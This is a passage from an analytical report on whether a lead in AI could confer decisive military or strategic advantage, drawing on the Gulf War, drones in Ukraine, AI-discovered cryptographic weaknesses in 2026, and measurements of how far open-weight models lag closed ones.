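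Sabotage might also fail to do enough damage. A cyberattack could ruin one training run, but the developer would still have its researchers, its methods and probably copies of earlier models. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only early on, because a country with a large enough lead has already trained the AI it needs. The threat also depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable, and every country has good reason to protect its own.

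Escalation is the other main objection. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the defence analyst Karl Mueller examines how a country could deter attacks on its AI projects. Nuclear threats might prevent a large missile strike, but they would not be believable against a minor cyberattack, especially one that nobody could trace. A threat to sabotage the attacker's AI in return might not deter a country that is losing the race, since it might accept damage to both sides' projects if the leader would lose more. The victim would then have to threaten something worse, and each side might misjudge how far the other would go.

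Sabotage could probably delay some AI projects, and fear of it might make leaders more cautious. But it is less reliable than nuclear deterrence, because it depends on good intelligence and quick decisions, and the two countries most likely to try it both have nuclear weapons.

### Could fear of a power shift cause a war?

A country may have reason to fight if it expects to become much weaker. Suppose it would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over a prize today, but only a 20 per cent chance once its rival has better AI. If each side's losses from war equal 15 per cent of the prize's value, fighting now is worth 45 per cent of the prize on average. Later, the rival could expect 65 per cent from a war, so it would offer at most 35 per cent to avoid one. The weakening country does better by fighting now, unless the rival can credibly promise to share more. But if each side's losses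 would equal the prize's full value, as they easily could in a nuclear war, fighting now would on average leave the country worse off than giving up the prize.

The American monopoly is evidence that preventive wars are not inevitable. The United States knew that its lead would shrink, had a weapon its rival lacked, and still did not attack. But it expected to remain independent even after it lost its invulnerability. A country that expected a rival's AI to dominate it permanently would have a stronger motive to attack.

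In a paper from October 2026, Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a country would start a war over AI. Many leaders still regard superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China risking nuclear war over what looks like harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a country might do so again if a rival were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Mueller adds that China might not want to stop American research at all. It could let the Americans make the discoveries, then steal or copy them and try to put them to use faster.

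Specialists disagree about whether faster progress would make war more likely. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period when nobody knows who is ahead, so a fast and open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous, because competitors cut corners and a country that thinks its deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which seems unlikely while both governments treat AI as a military secret.

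Fear could also lead to war by accident. A government that doubted its second-strike capability might put its missiles on higher alert, let lower-ranking officers launch them, or hand more decisions to machines. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that nuclear powers are less likely to use AI in such dangerous ways when they are confident that their weapons would survive an attack. He recalls a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction, but an officer who trusted the machine more might have reported an attack.

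Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory.

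## Precision weapons in 1991 and drones in Ukraine

Nuclear deterrence protects only countries that have nuclear weapons or an ally willing to use them. Iraq had neither when it invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and its defeat became a well-known modern example of what a technological lead can do. Aschenbrenner compares the advantage he expects from superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq.

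### The Gulf War

According to *The Victor* (Jamieson 2015), the coalition consisted of the United States and 38 other countries. It began bombing on 17 January 1991 and sent in its ground forces on 24 February. Four days later it had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait.

In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) puts the coalition's forces at 795,000 and its deaths at 240, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, another one-sided victory, was more than ten times as high. Iraq had several hundred thousand soldiers in the area, and estimates of how many died range from a few thousand to about 100,000. The American corps that did the heaviest fighting destroyed as many as 1,350 Iraqi tanks and lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire.

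Hardly anyone expected so few coalition deaths. The best published forecast was wrong by a factor of three, most were more than ten times too high, and some official projections reportedly missed by a factor of more than 200. Even experts who knew both sides' weapons in detail could not predict how the difference in weapons would affect the fighting.

The coalition freed Kuwait but did not march on Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

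### The "revolution in military affairs"

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, and other Soviet officers predicted a change of this kind, which they called a "military-technical revolution". The United States was developing sensors and guided weapons that could hit tank columns far behind the front. If computers linked the sensors to the weapons, an army could find a target and destroy it within minutes. Ogarkov argued in 1984 that such weapons were becoming almost as effective as small nuclear ones. He also worried that Soviet industry could not make the electronics.

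Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, took these writings seriously. After the Gulf War he had his colleague Andrew Krepinevich assess whether the revolution had begun. Marshall later preferred the name "revolution in military affairs", because he thought new organisations and methods would matter as much as new equipment. In a 1994 article, Krepinevich counted this revolution among ten since the fourteenth century, beginning with the infantry and artillery revolutions that Rogers had described a year earlier.

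Enthusiasts expected tank battles to disappear and precision strikes to decide future wars. The Gulf War was weak evidence for this, since only about 8 per cent of the bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used were guided. The wars in Bosnia and Kosovo then strengthened American faith in air power. *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* points out that large local ground forces were fighting in both wars, but that this did little to weaken that faith.

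### The battle of 73 Easting

Biddle thought both of the usual explanations for the coalition's low losses were wrong. The first was that superior technology had destroyed the Iraqi army or its will to fight before the ground war began, but about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and the crews of at least 600 fought back. The second was that the coalition had better tanks, but the US Marines, who mostly had tanks from the 1960s, lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in California, units with the newest American tanks nearly always lost mock battles to a highly skilled opponent with simulated Soviet ones.

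The other explanation was Iraqi incompetence. Biddle agreed that the Iraqis fought badly, but many earlier armies had too, and none of their opponents had suffered such light losses. He argued that technology and skill had multiplied each other's effects.

His main evidence came from the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February, in a sandstorm, three American cavalry troops ran into a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard. One troop, with 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles, destroyed 69 Iraqi vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113 vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle and killed one soldier.

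The Iraqis had made two serious mistakes. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles could not stop a shell, and in a flat desert they showed the Americans where to aim. Iraqi lookouts also failed to warn the main force. After weeks of bombing, many crews had learned to leave their tanks and take shelter when they heard explosions, so some did so just as the ground attack began.

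Researchers had recorded the battle in enough detail to replay it on a computer and change one thing at a time. Biddle used runs that varied the two Iraqi mistakes and two American technologies: thermal sights, which detect heat through sand and darkness, and control of the air. One run also made the Americans less skilful by stringing out their formation on the approach.

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost, out of 68 |
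|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Exposed tanks, no warning (as in the real battle) | 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Exposed tanks | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Control of the air only | Exposed tanks, no warning | 16 |
| Control of the air only | Exposed tanks | 39 |
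| Neither | Exposed tanks, no warning | 40 |
| Both, with a strung-out formation | Exposed tanks, no warning | More than 25 |

Correcting either mistake alone hardly helped the Iraqis, but correcting both raised American losses from 2 vehicles to almost 50. Thermal sights gave the Americans an extra 1,600 metres of range in the sandstorm, but only against exposed tanks. Iraqi tanks below ground level could stay hidden until the Americans were close enough for both sides to shoot.

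Biddle concluded that technology widens the gap in performance between skilled and unskilled armies. It makes mistakes more damaging than before, but may do little to change wars between equally skilled opponents. He therefore advised the United States not to fund new weapons by cutting training.

The simulation supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Against the Iraqis as they fought in 1991, taking away both technologies raised American losses twentyfold, so technology mattered a great deal. The claim about skilled opponents depends mainly on the run in which the Iraqis made neither mistake. In that run the Americans attacked exactly as they had in 1991, but a real commander who met a well-hidden enemy might have stopped and called for artillery, or gone around. The simulation also covered only one battle, in a flat desert, and Biddle accepted that later weapons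 might work differently.

### Iraq after 2003 and Afghanistan

In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq with about a quarter as many troops as in 1991, and this time roughly two-thirds of the bombs were guided. They took Baghdad in three weeks. Afghanistan's Taliban government had fallen in 2001 after about two months of American bombing and attacks by Afghan allies, who had only a few hundred American special forces and intelligence officers with them.

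Neither victory produced lasting control. In May 2003 the American authorities in Iraq dissolved the Iraqi army, which left several hundred thousand trained men without work. Insurgents avoided open battle and planted roadside bombs, which caused roughly half of American combat deaths. Guided weapons can destroy the targets their users find, but the insurgents were hard to find because they looked like civilians.

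Violence in Iraq fell sharply in 2007 and 2008. The United States had sent about 30,000 more troops, but it had also started paying about 100,000 local men, many of them former insurgents, to fight on its side. Like Cortés, the Americans did much better once they had local allies. The improvement did not last long after American troops left in 2011. The Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured Mosul, Iraq's second city, in June 2014. The United States had as many as 100,000 troops in Afghanistan, yet the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 as the last American troops were leaving.

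These defeats show that the resources needed to govern a hostile country had fallen far less than those needed to defeat its army. They don't show that control was impossible, because the United States could have stayed longer in both countries.

### Who can adopt a new weapon

Iraq had bought modern tanks, aircraft and air defences before 1991 but could not use them well. The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a general explanation for such failures in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His adoption-capacity theory is that the spread of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an armed force has to change to use it.

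An expensive weapon that fits existing habits spreads to whoever can pay. Battleships spread this way because navies that already had them knew how to use better ones. Cheap innovations that require new habits can threaten established powers, which have the most to unlearn. Suicide bombing costs little, but older terrorist groups with settled methods, such as the Basque group ETA, never adopted it. The first user's lead should last longest when an innovation is both expensive and disruptive. Aircraft carriers are the best example, since no other navy has matched the American carrier fleet in the eighty years since the Second World War. Countries that can't adopt an innovation may look for a counter to it or an ally that has it.

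The theory is hard to test because organisational flexibility is difficult to measure. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups as a measure of their flexibility, but critics have argued that size would be a better one.

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) adds that weapons themselves have become harder to copy. In February 1906, Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, and Germany had a comparable ship in service less than four years later. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service about twelve years after the American F-22, and early J-20s had Russian engines. Spying did not close the gap, because stolen plans don't contain the experience that engineers gain by finding and fixing thousands of small faults.

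*China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) explains that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. Complexity makes such standards much harder to meet. If an aircraft had 1,000 essential parts and each worked on 99.9 per cent of flights, all of them would work on only 37 per cent of flights.

This is strong evidence against the assumption that rivals always catch up quickly. But twelve years is much shorter than the ninety that Europe needed to perfect a defense against siege cannon, and China has narrowed the gap since 2019. It now builds J-20s in large numbers with its own engines. Complexity also protects a leader much less from countermeasures than from imitation. China can weaken the American advantage without an equal fighter, because it has built missiles that could hit the airfields and carriers from which American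 fighters fly.

### Drones in Ukraine

Small drones are far easier to copy than fighter jets. The most common type in the war between Russia and Ukraine is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, usually straight into the target. Each costs a few hundred dollars, and most of its parts come from the consumer market, especially in China. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine dates the arrival of FPV drones to 2023, when Ukraine was short of artillery shells. Within months, Russia was also using them in large numbers.

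Both countries then increased production at a similar pace. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* gives Ukraine's output for earlier years, and RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026) reports the Ukrainian General Staff's figures for Russia.

| Year | Ukraine, all military drones | Russia, FPV drones only |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 | – |
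| 2024 | 2.2 million | – |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | About 4 million |
| 2026 | 7 million planned | More than 7 million planned |

Ukraine may have beaten its plan. In July 2026 President Zelensky said the country was producing 10 million drones a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). The Russian figures come from an enemy's intelligence service, but data from Russia's own statistics agency support the general trend. Output of drones and related systems was 117 per cent higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, according to agency figures cited by Ukrainian News.

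In June 2026, Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, claimed a 1.5-to-1 advantage over Russia in FPV drones (Zavadska 2026, *Ukraine Now Has 1.5-to-1 Advantage Over Russia in FPV Drones*). Even if he was right, that lead is small compared with the coalition's in 1991.

### How many losses drones cause

The Ukrainian security council attributes 60 per cent of Russian losses to FPV drones. In Thomas (2026), *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, attributes 95 per cent of battlefield strikes to drones of all kinds. The claims are compatible because many strikes hit vehicles, buildings or nothing important.

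ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of 302,000 Russians killed or wounded by drones between 1 January and 25 October 2026, or about 1,000 a day. The ministry has video of every strike, which makes the count more reliable than most wartime claims. It may still be too high, because video can't always show whether a soldier was hurt and Ukrainian units earn points toward equipment for confirmed hits. Drones are clearly the leading cause of death at the front, but their exact share is uncertain.

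### Jamming and counter-jamming

The first defence against small drones was to jam the radio link between the drone and its pilot. By spring 2023, on one British estimate, Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian jamming. During 2023 and 2024 both armies put jammers on vehicles and in trenches. Pilots switched to frequencies the jammers did not cover, and engineers then built jammers that covered those too.

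In 2024 Russia began to use drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the camera's picture, so there is no radio signal to jam. Ukraine had its own version in use by early 2025. By September 2026 such drones made up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The cable adds weight and can snag, so both sides have also developed software that lets a drone complete its attack after losing contact with the pilot. Soldiers defend against drones by hanging nets over roads and carrying shotguns.

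Armies can also attack the people and equipment behind the drones. In May 2026 Syrskyi said Russia was adding four regiments, 24 battalions and 162 batteries to counter Ukrainian drones (Romanenko, 2026, *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs*). Cheap drones can therefore force an enemy into an expensive reorganisation.

### Interceptors and jet drones

Another contest has developed over Ukraine's cities. Russia bought long-range Shahed drones from Iran in 2022 and then began building them itself. They are slow and fairly cheap, but shooting them down with missiles that cost far more would have exhausted Ukraine's defences. Ukraine responded with small, fast drones that chase and destroy the Shaheds.

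*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how these interceptors became effective at scale in spring 2026. Interceptor flights rose by nearly 55 per cent between February and March. Russia launched 2,500 drones in one week in May, and Ukraine shot down so many that month that Russian attacks declined noticeably afterwards.

Russia replied with jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June, 1,500 in July and 2,730 in September. They reach about 500 kilometres an hour. Ukraine's fastest interceptors at the time reached 300 to 400, according to ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026). *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that machine-gun crews could have six seconds to react instead of about a minute.

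Ukraine had some warning, because on 4 June Syrskyi said that Russia planned to make half of its strike drones jet-powered, as Struck-Feshchenko (2026) reported in *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%*. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to prepare. Ukraine knew about the new weapon but had no counter to it, much as Venice knew about the French guns for almost four years before it began making its own.

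Ukraine intercepted about 55 per cent of Russia's jet drones in September. By 6 December it was intercepting at least 80 per cent of them, and 95 to 100 per cent of the older propeller-driven type, according to Mykhailo Drapatyi, Syrskyi's successor. This defence was not yet cheap, however. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, also reports that F-16 fighters account for 40 per cent of the jet drones shot down, and that their missiles are in short supply.

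Russia can also send more drones. If the share that gets through falls from 45 to 20 per cent, Russia needs to launch 2.25 times as many to land the same number of hits. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia ordered more than 100,000 drones in 2026, as Katola (2026) reported in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*.

### No lasting edge

By December 2026 neither Russia nor Ukraine had gained a lasting edge from drones. Ukraine's interceptors had the advantage for a few months before Russia's jet drones arrived, and Ukraine could partly counter those within about six months. Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones lasted perhaps a year. These leads were shorter than the fourteen months Gustavus Adolphus's enemies took to copy his volley fire. Both countries were fighting for high stakes, could examine each other's wreckage every day and bought many parts from the same Chinese suppliers.

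Drones have still changed the war. They make it very dangerous to gather soldiers and vehicles for an attack, which helps the defender. In July Syrskyi said that Russia's 2026 offensive had failed although Russia had nearly twice as many troops (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Syrsky Says Russia's 2026 Offensive Failed Despite Nearly 2-to-1 Troop Advantage*). As a Ukrainian general he had an interest in saying so, but he did not expect victory soon, according to *General Syrsky Optimistic, Says Strike Campaign Is Working* (Korshak, 2026). Russia has done better attacking cities from the air, where it can choose its targets. The United Nations counted 95 per cent more civilian deaths in October 2026 than in October 2025.

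The United States has the largest military budget but has been slower to change. Euromaidan Press quotes an estimate that the US makes about 100,000 combat drones a year, a small fraction of what Ukraine or Russia produces. The United States could easily afford millions, but it has not had to fight a war that depended on them.

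## AI-found weaknesses in cryptography and software

Cyberattacks, unlike drones, need almost no manufacturing, so a lead in AI should bring an advantage there sooner than in most other weapons. In 2026, AI models found flaws in software and in the mathematics of encryption that human experts had missed for years. These discoveries were a first real test of whether AI gives attackers a sudden lead over defenders, though conditions favored defenders because the companies that found the flaws wanted them fixed.

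### The HAWK attack

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. A team that included researchers in the Netherlands designed it to resist quantum computers, which could break most current signature schemes if anyone built a large enough one. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) calls HAWK experimental. NIST, the US standards agency, was considering it as a future standard, and it had survived two years of expert review.

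Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found a much better attack. Several copies of the model worked together for about 60 hours, with usage fees of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised them was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly advised on organising the work.

Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits. Breaking a 64-bit scheme takes about 2^64 steps, and each bit lost halves that number. The attack roughly halved HAWK's strength in bits. The smallest version fell from 64 bits to 38, which cut the number of steps needed to break it by a factor of about 67 million. At a billion steps a second, the time needed would drop from nearly 600 years to less than five minutes. The larger versions were still impractical to attack.

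HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Anthropic had told them about the attack in June, so they'd had weeks to consider their response. They could have doubled the key size, but that would have removed much of the scheme's appeal. They lost years of work by withdrawing it, but nobody else had to do anything, because no bank, browser or army relied on HAWK. Wetmore (2026) argues in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the review process worked exactly as it should. That is fair, and people had broken candidates at a late stage before. But we can infer little from this case about what would happen if a similar flaw turned up in a scheme that billions of people use.

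The same model also made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far from practical and does not work on the full cipher. The model took a week to find it, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key. This difference gives attackers a small advantage, because they need only attacks that run, which are easier to check, while defenders also have to worry about theoretical ones.

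### The lattice results

On 30 November Anthropic published further results, this time about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems seem hard even for quantum computers, so NIST based two of its new standards on them: ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use lattices with a repeating structure, which makes them faster but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

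Anthropic's model found a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. The computation it needs grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected as the repeating blocks get bigger. For comparison, doubling the block size n from 256 to 512 multiplies the number of steps by 2^256 if an algorithm takes 2^n steps, but by only about 130,000 if it takes n^(log₂ n) steps.

The standards, however, keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more blocks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who had seen the results two weeks early, found that the new attack takes vastly more computation than older attacks that were already impractical. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for it to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, but it is not known whether any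 improvement will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the stronger versions, and design systems so that they can replace any one scheme quickly.

Some of the results helped defenders. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without the repeating structure, and other findings strengthened the theoretical case for trusting these lattices.

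On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its new standards and told organisations to move to them faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this assurance seems to cover only the research Anthropic had published. By then that research was not the public's main worry.

### The unpublished findings

On 2 December the NSA, the American agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, and two other government offices warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weakened "some cryptography currently in use". The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". British officials confirmed an undisclosed finding and also saw no immediate threat, according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

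Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing bugs in the code can't remove them. They are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's new standards. The companies are keeping their methods and the dates of discovery secret.

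Outsiders could only guess which schemes had the weaknesses. The programmer Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods the NSA had told its users to remove that the secret might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. He thought the attack might not need a quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusted that one such curve was broken, but noted that cryptographers define "broken" differently from most people. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) stresses that neither the companies nor the government have said whether the findings crack any standard or only weaken the assumptions behind it.

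A 256-bit elliptic curve has a strength of about 128 bits. An attack that removed ten of those bits would make the curve about a thousand times easier to break, but it would still be impossible to break in practice. An attack as good as the one on HAWK would leave about 64 bits, which a rich government could afford to break. The official statements fit the weaker attack better, but they don't rule out one of intermediate strength that further work could improve.

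### What defenders did with AI

Most successful cyberattacks exploit mistakes in software, not weak mathematics, and AI is very good at finding these mistakes too. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every program the company gave it, including several encryption libraries. The company therefore did not release the model to everyone at first. Through Project Glasswing, it gave early access to large technology and security firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

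The clearest result is in the web browser Firefox, where Anthropic's models found multiple flaws, several of them severe, and the browser's developer, Mozilla, fixed them. This shows that defenders can benefit from a head start, but not that they got ahead of attackers, who need only one unfixed flaw. By July, Anthropic was also reporting that models were finding bugs faster than people could confirm and repair them. A head start of a few months is worth less if repairs take longer than that.

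AI can also help prove that whole classes of flaw are absent. In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found. Unlike a test, which tries only some of the inputs a program might receive, a proof can cover all of them. Such proofs used to require a huge amount of work from specialists, who spent about 20 person-years on one for seL4, the core of a small operating system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* gives the example of a proof that certain test programs built from one library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

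That is a narrow guarantee, and 123 libraries are a tiny part of the world's software. A proof also covers only the properties that someone thought to state. A program could implement an elliptic-curve method perfectly and still be insecure because the curve was weak. But proofs could matter a great deal in the long run, because they are one of the few defences that a more capable attacker can't outthink. An attacker would have to look for something the proof left out.

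### Finding, repairing and replacing

A flaw stays useful to an attacker until its victims have replaced whatever contains it. The delays in 2026 were very uneven.

| Weakness | Time to find | Time to check | Repair | Replacement in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | 60 hours, including checking | – | Withdrawn the day after publication | None needed |
| Weakened AES | A week | Nearly a month | None needed | None needed |
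| Lattice attack | Not published | Two weeks for the panel's first assessment | None needed so far | None needed so far |
| Unpublished findings | Secret | Secret | New standards, available since 2024 | Mid-2027 for Anthropic and OpenAI, up to 2035 for the US government |

Replacement is by far the longest delay. Mozilla can send a corrected browser to most of its users within days. Changing an encryption method is harder, because both ends of a connection have to support the new one, and some devices have the old one built into their hardware. An American executive order from June set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important government systems and 2035 for the rest (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). NIST's plan, published in October, would forbid the old methods only after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). NIST has since promised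 a faster timetable.

Defenders were lucky to have a replacement. Cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers, and the standards they produced also protect against these findings. Similarly, Italian engineers were already experimenting with bastions when Charles VIII invaded. If AI broke a scheme with no tested successor, cryptographers would first have to design and review one, which took NIST about eight years for ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

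Replacing an encryption scheme also comes too late to protect messages that an enemy has already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt once they can. Replacement does still protect against forged signatures, because they are useless once nobody accepts the old scheme.

### If the finder had kept quiet

A secret attack on HAWK would have been of little use at first. The finder would have had to wait for NIST to approve the scheme and for people to adopt it, and hope that no one else spent $100,000 on the same search. Even then, the attack would not have broken the larger versions of HAWK. The lattice attack requires an impossibly large quantum computer.

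A practical attack on cryptography in use would be much more valuable. Its owner could read secret messages and perhaps forge the signatures that computers rely on to recognise genuine software updates. If a rival was three months behind in AI and needed two years to replace its systems after finding the flaw for itself, the owner could use the attack for 27 months. Publishing the flaw on the first day would shorten that period by only three months, but would warn everyone that their systems were vulnerable.

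Britain had such a window in the Second World War. It read many German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine, and Germany never realised how many. The intelligence saved ships and helped to win battles, but Britain still needed fleets and armies to use it. Britain also had to hide its source, for example by sending a plane to "discover" a convoy whose position it already knew. In February 1942 the German submarine service added a fourth rotor to its machines, mainly as a precaution, and Britain could not read most of the service's Atlantic messages for about ten months. Germany was reading British convoy messages for much of the same period.

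Modern states depend far more on computers than they once did, so an attacker today could do more than read messages. But breaking encryption doesn't by itself give an attacker control of a machine, and nuclear command systems have separate channels that the attacker would have to silence at the same time. An attacker with a two-year window of access could badly damage a rival, but would gain dominance only if it could turn that access into a permanent advantage before the rival noticed.

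A country that secretly knows a scheme is weak will also want to stop using it, but its advice to its own agencies can reveal the secret, as Valsorda's reading of the NSA's list suggests. The quantum threat makes such advice somewhat less revealing, since it gives every government another reason to change its encryption.

### Secrecy or disclosure

The American government has tried to control the discoveries. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. The agency has also proposed security clearances for such work and a first look at any important result. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make these decisions because code-breaking is a matter of national security.

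Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the policy will fail because foreign companies can do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The joint statement supports him to some extent, since two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind. If Chinese developers kept working on cryptography during the pause, the American lead in that field could have shrunk by about two-thirds.

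The case for some secrecy is still strong, because publishing a working attack before people can protect themselves would give it to criminals as well as governments. But the partial disclosure in December also did harm. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, lost more than a fifth of its value (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). Soghoian fears that organisations will rush their upgrades and break important systems. He would prefer the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak.

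He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, since they have always existed and the agency says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. Only people with access to classified information can answer. If the agency did know, the United States has already held a secret lead of this kind, perhaps for years, without coming to dominate its main rivals.

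## How fast AI spreads and how well armed forces adopt it

By most estimates from 2026, the best downloadable AI models are four to ten months behind the best ones that companies keep to themselves. A lead that short matters little if armed forces need years to make good use of a new model, but it could matter a great deal if they can use one immediately or if AI speeds up its own adoption.

### How far behind are the followers?

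Most of the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, are American, while most of the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, are Chinese. The gap between open and closed models therefore overlaps with the gap between China and the United States. The overlap is incomplete because Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, and OpenAI and Google have published the weights of some smaller ones.

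The research group Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch's rule is generous to open models, because it counts one as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of simulated reruns of the scores. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the gap rises to six months.

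The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compares the best released American and Chinese models. It uses a statistical method from school exams that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts that Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026. DeepSeek scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek would solve half the time.

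The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI included private tests, which developers can't easily train for. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that open models were much further behind on private tests than on public ones.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier at cyberattack. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months.

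| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
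| UK AISI, 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6–7 months |

A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. In July, British and American government testers gave models 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. Moonshot's Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model on this test, scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

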